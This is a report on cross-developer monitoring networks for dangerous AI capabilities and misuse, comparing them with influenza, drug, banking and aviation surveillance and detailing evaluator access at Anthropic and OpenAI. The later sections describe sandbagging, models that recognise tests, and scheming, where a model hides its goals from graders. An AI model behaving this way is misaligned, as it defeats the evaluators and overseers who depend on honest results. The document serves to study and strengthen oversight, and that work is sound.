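# Monitoring networks for dangerous AI capabilities and misuse across developers

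## What would a monitoring network across AI developers do?

In a monitoring network for AI, frontier developers (companies that train some of the most capable AI models), outside testers and public bodies would tell one another what they learn about dangerous models and dangerous users, so that somebody could see patterns that no company sees alone. Six large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director described its work in testimony in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). Parts of a wider network already operate, but separately.

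Much of the information the network would carry comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a common format in which testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and give the model tools to look for it. A model that finds the flag has shown some skill at breaking in. The institute also uses automatically graded question sets, has experts probe a model in conversation, and compares how well people do a task with the model and with older tools such as internet search.

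A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including deception, help with acquiring weapons, and cyber-offence, which means finding weaknesses in software, writing code to exploit them and making good decisions once inside a network. These abilities cause harm only when a person or the model itself uses them for a harmful end. A person who does so is misusing the model, as when a criminal has a coding assistant write the software for an extortion scheme. A model may do so if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developer did not intend. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned.

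A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which someone must act. For example, a developer might decide before testing begins that if a model can take over a defended practice network unaided, the developer will withhold it until stronger safeguards are ready. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic judged the cyber abilities of its model Mythos 5 hazardous enough to hold back its release. Without a threshold, a company makes that kind of decision when the model is finished and customers are waiting. The AI Security Institute also wants to attach to each threshold a set of evaluations and the results that would count as crossing it, though this was still an aim when it described its first year of work.

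### What a company cannot learn from its own tests

Shevlane and colleagues say that nothing replaces internal testing, because a developer's staff know how they built the model and have deeper access to it than any outsider who works through a public interface. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still takes place within the companies that build the models.

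Suppose a developer's new model solves twice as many hacking exercises as the last one. The developer can run the old model in the new harness (the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools, memory and limits during a test) to check that the harness didn't cause the improvement. But to learn whether the improvement is specific to its own training methods or whether every model of that size can now do the same, it needs other companies' models tested in the same way. The AI Security Institute builds such baselines by periodically running its tests on publicly available systems. It acknowledges that results depend on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's best performance, and that evaluators short of time cannot give every model the same effort. A company could try to build baselines from its rivals' released products, but not from their unreleased models.

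A developer that crosses a capability threshold does not know whether its competitors have crossed it too. If they are two years behind, holding the model back keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation for two years; if they are a month behind, the developer would do better to spend that month warning the people who will have to defend against it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, recently examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But METR took care not to invite conspicuous comparisons between the four on capability or safety, so readers of the public report learn little about how the companies differed.

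The remaining gap is in what each developer knows about its users. Suppose someone asks one company's chatbot for help attacking a water utility, is refused and loses the account, then opens another with a competitor the same evening. The competitor would see only a new customer, and the first company would have no record of what happened after it closed the account. As far as public sources show, nobody has documented a refused user switching services in this way, but the concern has a sound basis. Shevlane and colleagues point out that an ability one model lacks can come from the user, from hired people or from another AI system. Two services could therefore each supply a harmless-looking part of a harmful project.

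### Three flows of information

To fill these gaps, developers have to share models and documents with independent evaluators, organisations that test a developer's models or practices and that the developer does not control. In METR's exercise, for example, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem), and non-public information on how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies decide which of their non-public facts it could disclose, and then published an industry-wide report that no company could veto.

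Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, and METR says that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. This removes one source of dependence on the companies, but METR still depends on them for access. OpenAI has since gone further, announcing agreements in November 2026 that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to internal models and systems, with some of the researchers embedded in the company as evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

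Signs of misuse have to pass between developers. The main channel for this is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, threats, and "capabilities of concern". Its *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and gives information about potential threat actors as an example of what members may share. On that wording, the agreement would cover a user who tried to trick a model out of its safeguards, but it is less clear whether it would cover one who simply asked, was refused and left. The same update reports that members have shared information of the kinds covered and improved their safety and security as a result, though this is the Forum's assessment of its own scheme.

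All of this sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) writes that it may be informal and continuous, and that a developer can brief a government agency on a new capability before anything has gone wrong. The Forum asks for clearer legal frameworks and protections, so that companies have a reason to share and less to fear if they do.

Finally, incident reports bring in evidence from outside the laboratory. A comparison table by the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as one-way communication, typically from industry to an authority, within a fixed period after the event. It distinguishes this from incident response, in which the affected parties and internal teams communicate in real time to contain the damage. Shevlane and colleagues use "incident reporting" more broadly, to include a developer telling its peers about a worrying test result. A monitoring network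 needs more than reports from industry to an authority, because the victim of an attack may have evidence that the developer lacks. Australia faced this problem in 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the government called the company's disclosure inadequate and accepted 18 recommendations from a review. These included considering compulsory reporting within set time limits and exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses.

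### Where the idea came from

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that facial recognition and convincing fake video had caught governments off guard, even though the underlying techniques had been in research for more than a decade. They wrote that officials learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They proposed that governments systematically measure and monitor AI development. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as how well an image-recognition system works on different groups of people. Monitoring means repeating the measurement to see what changes.

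The paper lists "early warning systems" among the uses of monitoring. The computing power used to train a language model is directly related to the model's potential for good or harm, so a government that knew where large amounts of computing power were in use would have early notice of who was about to build a highly capable system. Most of the proposed sources were public, such as research papers, scores on standard tests and products on sale. A footnote says that governments would not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could get, although elsewhere the paper allows companies and governments to share confidential information about security threats. The limit on access probably made the proposal easier to accept, but it would also have kept governments away from the internal models and practices that METR examined five years later.

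*Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed moving the monitoring inside the companies. Its 21 authors included Whittlestone and Clark, along with staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The lead author's public summary, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), used the 2021 phrase in its title. Before a large training run, a developer tests smaller or older models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It repeats the tests at intervals during training. Outside researchers and auditors run their own tests before release, and the developer keeps monitoring afterward because users discover applications that nobody planned for. A bad enough result at any stage is grounds to delay or pause training, change the method, or restrict or withdraw the product. The developer also reports worrying results to other developers, third parties or regulators, so its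 safety procedure begins to resemble a monitoring network.

The paper describes several ways such a system could fail to give warning. Some abilities appear only in large models, so tests on small ones miss them. Others go unnoticed in models that have already been released. For example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance. A model that can tell when it is being tested might also behave well only during the test. Having more evaluators try different methods on different models would raise the chance of finding unnoticed abilities, but it would help much less with a model that recognises tests in general.

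### A central hub or direct exchange

Whittlestone and Clark suggested, as one option, a network of experts in government and academia "with a central team coordinating and synthesizing". In this hub arrangement, members send their findings to the central team, which compares them and passes on what others need. The 2023 paper sketched a direct exchange between developers. Each company would promptly tell the others about unexpected or important alignment failures. It would also tell them when a model had passed certain dangerous-capability thresholds, withholding further detail until release.

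A hub needs one channel per member, whereas a network in which every member deals with every other needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels for *n* members, or 15 for the six companies in the Forum and 66 for a dozen participants. The stronger argument for a hub is that it could limit what competitors learn about each other's progress. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a company may cut corners on safety to catch up if shared results show that it is falling behind, and that news of a rival's progress may lead it to rush its own release. They therefore suggest setting the reporting thresholds high, so that the reports reveal little. In principle, a hub could do better by announcing that some developer has crossed a threshold without naming it, though with only a handful of frontier developers, the others might well guess which one it was.

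But a hub concentrates dangerous material. Test results can show that a new kind of attack is possible, and attackers could use the same techniques that testers use to draw out an ability. A hub also takes time to check what it receives. That delay may be tolerable for capability results, since the AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks for its lightest round of testing, including quality checks and reporting, and several weeks for its deepest. It is far too long for misuse warnings, because a user can open a new account the same evening. The most plausible arrangement is therefore for companies to send misuse warnings directly to each other and for a hub to collect slower evidence such as capability results.

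There have been at least three proposals for hubs since 2024. That year, researchers proposed a clearinghouse that would receive reports from many sources, check them and pass them to those who can act. Hersman argued in July 2026 for an AI "threat fusion center". Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange to circulate intelligence on threats from AI agents.

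### What exists in December 2026

Independent testing is the best developed part of such a network. Government institutes such as Britain's test models before release, and an international network links several of them. METR has worked with four developers at once and tentatively planned to repeat this in late 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the six signatories of a White House accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The commitment applies to each company separately and does not require their auditors to share findings with each other.

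The Forum's agreement covers exchange only among member developers. Incident reporting still depends largely on promises. Australia has proposed rules but has no draft law or starting date for them. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a "Paris call" that commits the companies to some independent testing and to early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had yet explained how the commitments would be enforced.

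METR's findings, the warnings Forum members send one another, and the notices governments receive go to different people under different terms. As far as public sources show, nobody is responsible for reading them together.

The most likely candidate for such a network is a planned standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the body with other leading companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays unconfirmed reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, modelled on the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by December. The plan is for the body to set rules for reporting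 incidents and to certify auditors, but 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the American government's own testing centre.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments failed to build monitoring systems, private companies would fund their own and design them to serve narrow commercial interests. Governments have built some testing capacity since then, so that condition is only partly met. It is also too early to conclude that a body without published rules serves its founders. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr instead urge governments outside the United States and China to share testing facilities and set up a common system for monitoring incidents, in a late October commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI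 Safety* (2026).

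## What do monitoring networks in other fields show?

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a network of influenza laboratories that turns test results from more than a hundred countries into one recommendation twice a year. Nobody yet does the same for AI. Drug regulators, banks and airlines also take part in monitoring systems, with different rules about who reports and who reads the reports. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses these three as partial models for overseeing AI systems in use. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) examines six institutions for lessons about AI, including the bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy. Neither work includes the influenza network among its examples, so the comparison here is an illustration and not a proposal from either. It is useful because researchers have measured for decades how well the network's choices turn out.

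### How the influenza network works

Influenza viruses pick up small mutations that gradually change their surface proteins, a process called antigenic drift. Antibodies from an earlier infection or vaccination then recognise the virus less well, so manufacturers have to update the vaccine. The network has followed this drift since 1952. It began with 26 laboratories and had grown to 152 institutions in 113 countries by 2018, according to Zhang and Wood (2018), in *The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System*.

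The work starts in national influenza centres, which governments designate and WHO recognises. *Strengthening influenza surveillance capacity in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* explains that a centre must detect infections, follow their spread, report on time and send a representative selection of specimens to one of WHO's collaborating centres. According to WHO's *Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System*, the network tested about 3.5 million specimens in 2017 and sent about 40,000 of them, or roughly one in ninety, to the collaborating centres. The collaborating centres characterised about 10,000 viruses that year.

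Scientists characterise a virus by reading its genes and testing how well existing antibodies recognise it. They infect ferrets with the current vaccine strain, collect antibodies from the animals' blood and see how strongly these react with the new virus. A weak reaction suggests that the vaccine will protect people less well. Seven collaborating centres now operate in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three more are expected in Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong, according to WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026).

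The collaborating centres supply the rest of the network with reagents, reference panels (sets of known samples for checking a test) and candidate vaccine viruses, because results would be hard to compare if each laboratory used its own materials. According to *Reflections on The Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS)*, standard procedures and common reagents were among the network's first concerns. In AI testing, a reference model (a fixed model that every evaluator tests) could similarly help make results comparable.

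The experts meet in February to choose strains for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. For the September 2026 meeting, WHO (2026) invited representatives of the collaborating centres, national centres and regulatory laboratories, along with specialists in animal influenza and in modelling how viruses evolve. The invited groups did not include vaccine manufacturers, which have to act on the result. The agenda covered the laboratory data, the state of influenza worldwide and studies of vaccinated people's blood, followed by the choice of strains. The experts also considered whether new candidate vaccines were needed against any animal viruses in case of a pandemic. WHO announced its recommendations on 25 September.

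*Universal Vaccines and Vaccine Platforms to Protect against Influenza Viruses* points out that national regulators usually follow these recommendations but decide for themselves which vaccines to license. The same review estimates that a given strain needs replacing every two or three years.

### How often the choice turns out well

Choosing the strains and growing the vaccine in eggs takes six to nine months, according to *Low effectiveness of influenza vaccines vis-à-vis mechanism of protection by vaccines*, and the virus keeps drifting in the meantime. This delay did harm in 2014. The article *Influenza* reports that laboratories first detected a drifted form of H3N2, a subtype of influenza A, in late March, after WHO had issued its vaccine recommendation for the coming northern winter.

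The drifted virus went on to dominate the season. By January 2015, more than two thirds of the H3N2 viruses in the United States differed from the vaccine strain, according to *Early Estimates of Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness*. Among 2,321 patients at five American sites, vaccination had cut the risk of an influenza illness needing medical attention by only 23%. *H3N2 Mismatch of 2014–15 Northern Hemisphere Influenza Vaccines* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2015) found that vaccinated people's antibody levels against the circulating viruses were less than half their levels against the vaccine strain. Hospital admissions were high that winter, especially among people aged 65 and over, according to *Influenza Activity* (Appiah, Blanton and colleagues, 2015).

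Poor matches are common. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Netherlands from 2003/2004 through 2013/2014* covers eleven seasons and finds a mismatch in seven. The vaccine's estimated effectiveness was 20% in those seven seasons and 40% in the four with at least a partial match. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the range for the mismatched seasons extends below zero, so it is far from certain how much a mismatch reduces effectiveness. The match also varies widely by subtype. In China, the vaccine strain matched more than 90% of H1N1 viruses in every season from 2015 to 2025 in which laboratories detected that subtype. For H3N2, the match fell to about 7% in 2019–20, according to *Strain Matching of Seasonal Influenza Vaccines and Emergence of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Resistance*.

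More recently, the vaccine worked better than laboratory tests had suggested it would. Another drifted H3N2 virus, subclade K, emerged in August 2025, too late to be included in the northern hemisphere's vaccine. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* reports that it accounted for 83% of the H3N2 viruses that American scientists had genetically characterised by mid-February 2026. The ferret antibodies reacted poorly to it, but in England the vaccine still reduced the risk of emergency visits and hospital admissions for influenza by 72–75% in children and 32–39% in adults, which *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in England in autumn 2025* describes as the typical range.

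Canadian researchers found that the vaccine gave about 40% protection against H3N2. *Interim 2025/26 influenza vaccine effectiveness estimates with immuno-epidemiological considerations* lists people's immunity from earlier exposure as one possible explanation, which a ferret infected once in a laboratory would lack. WHO nevertheless replaced the H3N2 strain in its recommended vaccine in February 2026, according to Europa Press (*La OMS actualiza sus recomendaciones sobre la composición de las vacunas*).

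### What would carry over to AI

The influenza scientists can learn that a ferret test was too pessimistic because other researchers count the people who fall ill. AI evaluators have no comparable routine check. If a model solves more hacking exercises than its predecessor, nobody can yet look up how many additional break-ins followed. An AI network that copied the influenza network's laboratories and meetings but did not measure real-world harm would have trouble telling which of its tests to trust.

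A late warning about an AI model may still be useful, because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers much faster than a factory can grow a new vaccine. That is not true of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot take back copies that people already have.

The larger difference is that a developer that shares an unreleased model may be giving a trade secret to a competitor, whereas a national laboratory that sends a virus abroad is not. Even so, the influenza network gives its members reasons to take part beyond goodwill. Membership is voluntary, but the collaborating centres gain standing at home that helps them secure domestic funding, according to WHO. For viruses that could cause a pandemic, a 2011 agreement puts sharing samples on an equal footing with sharing the resulting benefits, such as vaccines.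 Companies that use the network contribute money, which has strengthened laboratories and other capacity in 86 countries, according to Huvos's *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat*. AI developers would probably also need something in return, such as earlier warnings about attackers or evidence that a regulator would accept.

A virus also varies less between tests than an AI model does, although it can change a little when scientists grow it in eggs, and WHO names separate strains for egg-based and cell-based vaccines. Ansari argues that when a model works as an agent, using tools and a lasting memory, its capability depends as much on the surrounding software as on the model. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with different software, get different results and both be right. A model, unlike a virus, may also recognise a test and behave better during it.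 Sending every evaluator the same model would not solve either problem.

### Drug safety: the regulator collects the reports

Ansari looks beyond arms control for precedents because AI monitoring has to cover inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Arms control suits the training of large models, which takes place in a few large facilities, but inference consists of huge numbers of small transactions spread across many companies and users. Medicines have a similar pattern of use, with millions of people taking a drug after a trial has tested it on a few thousand.

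Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug. The United States stores them in a database called FAERS and the European Union in one called EudraVigilance. In the United States, manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, while doctors and patients can report directly to the regulator. Ansari sees an advantage in having the regulator run the system, because a company with something to hide then has less control over what the regulator learns. He also notes that most harmful reactions to medicines are minor but a few are severe and need a rapid response, so the system has to pick those out quickly.

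The best-known weakness is under-reporting. In many cases, the doctor doesn't suspect the drug or doesn't find time to write the report. Trends are also hard to interpret because the share of injuries reported can change. If doctors report one injury in twenty this year and one in ten next year, after a newspaper story, reports will double even though the drug is no more dangerous.

Ansari considers this the right approach to monitoring AI systems' capabilities after release, because it examines a product as people use it. It would provide evidence about harnesses and uses that the developer never tested. But a patient usually knows which medicine they took, whereas the victim of a network attack may not know that the attacker used a model, let alone which company's. A dangerous capability that nobody has used yet would also produce no reports. This kind of reporting can therefore supplement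 capability evaluations for AI but can't replace them.

### Transaction monitoring: each bank reports to a common reader

Each bank sees only its own customers, the same problem AI companies face when a banned user opens an account elsewhere. Under rules from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions to a national financial intelligence unit. The rules protect banks from being sued over reports made in good faith and forbid them to warn the customer. The unit receives reports from every bank in the country, so it can connect reports that would mean little separately. The Egmont Group, an international association, links the national units.

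Ansari finds this system the closest of the three in structure to what monitoring deployed AI would need. It has grown over thirty years to cover more than 200 jurisdictions, and the authorities adjust the reporting triggers over time instead of fixing them in law. Its reach shows that checking customers on this scale is feasible, but it doesn't show how much crime the checks prevent. A common complaint is that banks report too much. They have reason to report anything doubtful, because a missed case can bring a heavy fine and a needless report has little consequence for them. Investigators may then struggle to find the serious cases.

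AI companies would probably produce even more false alarms. A payment has a sender, a recipient and an amount, but a question about a software flaw may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the engineer who has to repair it. Ansari adds that AI services receive enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs, and that examining each one intrudes on users' privacy. Users can also avoid monitoring altogether by running an open-weight model on their own laptops, where no company could see their requests and file a report.

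Banking faces a version of this last problem with cash, informal transfer networks and cryptocurrency. Ansari credits international coordination with keeping the financial system workable despite them, and expects people to evade AI monitoring in the same way if it lacks similar coordination. Coordination could help when a user moves to a company in another country, but it would do little when the user runs a model on a laptop.

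### Aviation: people can report without being punished

Pilots and air traffic controllers often notice a hazard because they have just made a mistake, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System takes away much of that reason. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, receives the reports and removes the names before anyone else can read them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

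Separate agencies, such as the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States and the BEA in France, investigate aviation accidents. Ansari considers it essential to keep airlines, regulators and investigators separate. He warns that otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. He also draws on the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the European Union could improve its AI Act's incident rules by separating reporting from liability, as aviation does.

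Confidential reports cover only what people notice and choose to disclose, so they cannot be used to measure how often something happens. Removing names also makes it harder to ask follow-up questions.

The protection pilots get for reporting hazards would be harder to reproduce for AI companies than for their employees. An engineer who reports a near miss mainly needs protection from the employer and the courts, and Australia's review has already recommended exploring similar protection. A company also worries about its rivals, which might recognise it even if a report doesn't name it. Pilots also have a motive to report hazards because they could be on board if one recurs, while the harm from an AI system may fall mostly on strangers.

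The separate investigator is the part of the aviation system that AI most clearly lacks. After a crash, the safety board has legal authority to examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, even if the airline objects. METR, by contrast, could see only what the four developers had agreed to show it.

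## What access do independent evaluators have?

An independent evaluator that receives only a finished model can report how the model performed on a set of tests. An evaluator working inside the company can also find out whether anyone reads the alerts from the company's monitoring software. How much a network could learn about a developer therefore depends on how much access the developer gives evaluators and what it lets them tell others. Evaluators also have information to keep confidential, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). They need to withhold some test questions from developers, because a test is of little use once a company can train its model on the questions.

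### Testing from outside

Most outside evaluations have worked through an API, which lets evaluators send requests to a model on the developer's servers, according to a paper by researchers mostly at the policy institute GovAI (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The developer typically supplies a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, shortly before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls the resulting evaluation a snapshot and thinks the science is too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe.

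When a model refuses every question about growing a dangerous virus, an evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards are blocking the answer. To find out, the evaluator needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside organisations working on cybersecurity and biological risks tested its models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI also asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Access to both versions lets an evaluator estimate how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed.

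A helpful-only model may still hide what it can do by deliberately doing badly when it recognises a test, which evaluators call sandbagging. Its scores would then look like those of a weaker model, so some evaluators also read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to this text and says it helped them identify sandbagging and other deception they might otherwise have missed.

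Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked evaluators to review its methods and results instead. OpenAI published which of their recommended changes it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Such reviewers can judge whether an experiment was well designed, but they have no results of their own to compare with the company's.

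### Why the final version may be too late

Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, thinks that even thorough testing of the finished model would miss too much. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, so harm could occur before the test. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

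Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) discusses scheming, in which a misaligned model deliberately conceals its intentions or abilities. The essay argues that a scheming model would escape detection in its final version only if it behaved well whenever the developer could catch it and its reasoning were so hard to interpret that no one could predict how it would act in other circumstances.

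Halfway through training, a model might write openly about pleasing its graders to protect its own goals. Further training might then remove these statements but leave the goals in place. An evaluator who tested several checkpoints would have a chance of seeing the tendency before the statements disappeared.

Apollo would also like evaluators to inspect the training data, including the tasks a model was trained on and the rewards it received. Tests in invented scenarios can reveal bad behaviour, but only the training records can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded it. The records may also show where the behaviour came from, which matters because a single faulty dataset is easier to fix than a weak incentive spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo worries that a hurried company will be tempted to conclude that a single dataset is to blame.

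Even the data would leave out the developer's decisions, so Apollo proposes a log of what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. Suppose staff see alarming statements in a model's reasoning and train it on more pleasant examples, then do the same a month later. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough of them the reasoning will look reassuring regardless of what the model is inclined to do. An evaluator who doesn't know about the corrections would trust the reasoning too much.

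Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It had not seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so it isn't clear how to test for one even with perfect access. Apollo also planned to do these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. But the argument for testing early also applies to ordinary dangerous capabilities. If a model can break into computer networks, the risk begins when the company's staff start giving it work. Assessments can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

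### Documents, staff and a desk inside the company

An evaluator needs access to a company's documents and staff to judge its procedures. When METR (2025) reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company supplied existing internal material, answered questions in writing and made key employees available for interviews. METR could then consider whether the report's conclusions followed from the evidence, including unpublished evidence.

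METR has depended on Anthropic for evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that an Anthropic report relied heavily on unpublished material, such as a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. An evaluator that works from documents may also have no way of learning about those it never received.

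An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the access of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. The evaluator can then attend meetings, ask the engineers who built a safety system how it works, and compare their answers with what the system does. The developer could instead build a copy of its internal systems for outside evaluators to test, but they would have trouble confirming that the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

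Embedding evaluators at the company can also be more secure than remote testing. A remote evaluator may need passwords and other credentials that an attacker could steal, whereas an embedded one can use the company's computers in a locked room. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

The first embedded reviews of internal monitoring, at Anthropic and OpenAI, were small, with one or two researchers working for about three weeks, but they found previously unknown weaknesses. In a separate six-day visit to OpenAI, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research asked how the company had assembled its datasets, then requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had gaps. They could have done this by email, but Charnock and colleagues expect that sensitive follow-up questions are easier to settle in person.

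### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement in October 2026. The company is creating three tiers of access, and METR has the highest, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes the company's agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models).

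The rows on Anthropic below draw on Reuters and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, with the duration taken from Charnock and colleagues. The rows on OpenAI draw on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and statements that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash marks a term that these sources do not give.

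| Arrangement | Scope | Duration and staff | Who decides on publication | What the company may redact, and whether the evaluator may discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations; SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | – | Anthropic must approve | – |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | – | The evaluator | Anthropic may redact; the evaluator may challenge this publicly |
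| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing, by the chief executive's pledge; six people | METR | Narrow categories: customer data, legally privileged material, details of model architecture. METR may describe and dispute redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Four months; six people | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
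| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; staff – | Transluce, but it may publish no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say whether this affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, under a preliminary agreement | – | – | – |
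| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | – | Goodfire will publish what it learns, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | – |

Evaluators' terms have improved considerably in a year. The sample contracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to Reuters. Under the new terms, METR at Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, can at least warn readers when something important is missing.

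An evaluator's right to discuss a redaction matters even when the redaction is justified. Suppose a report finds no sign that a company's models have misbehaved during internal use, but the company withheld half the records. Readers who don't know about the missing records will trust the finding more than they should.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how evaluators may speak to staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, UA.News reports. At OpenAI, Apollo may talk only to employees the company has authorised, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried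 about a manager's decision might well keep quiet under those conditions.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. This keeps rumors about the company from being presented as fact, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that Apollo did not find in documents.

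Anthropic keeps similar control in its lowest tier, where SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Of the reviews, SecureBio's deals most directly with a dangerous capability. Caution about publishing details of biological weapons is reasonable, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide whether the evaluator's overall judgement becomes public. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

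### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

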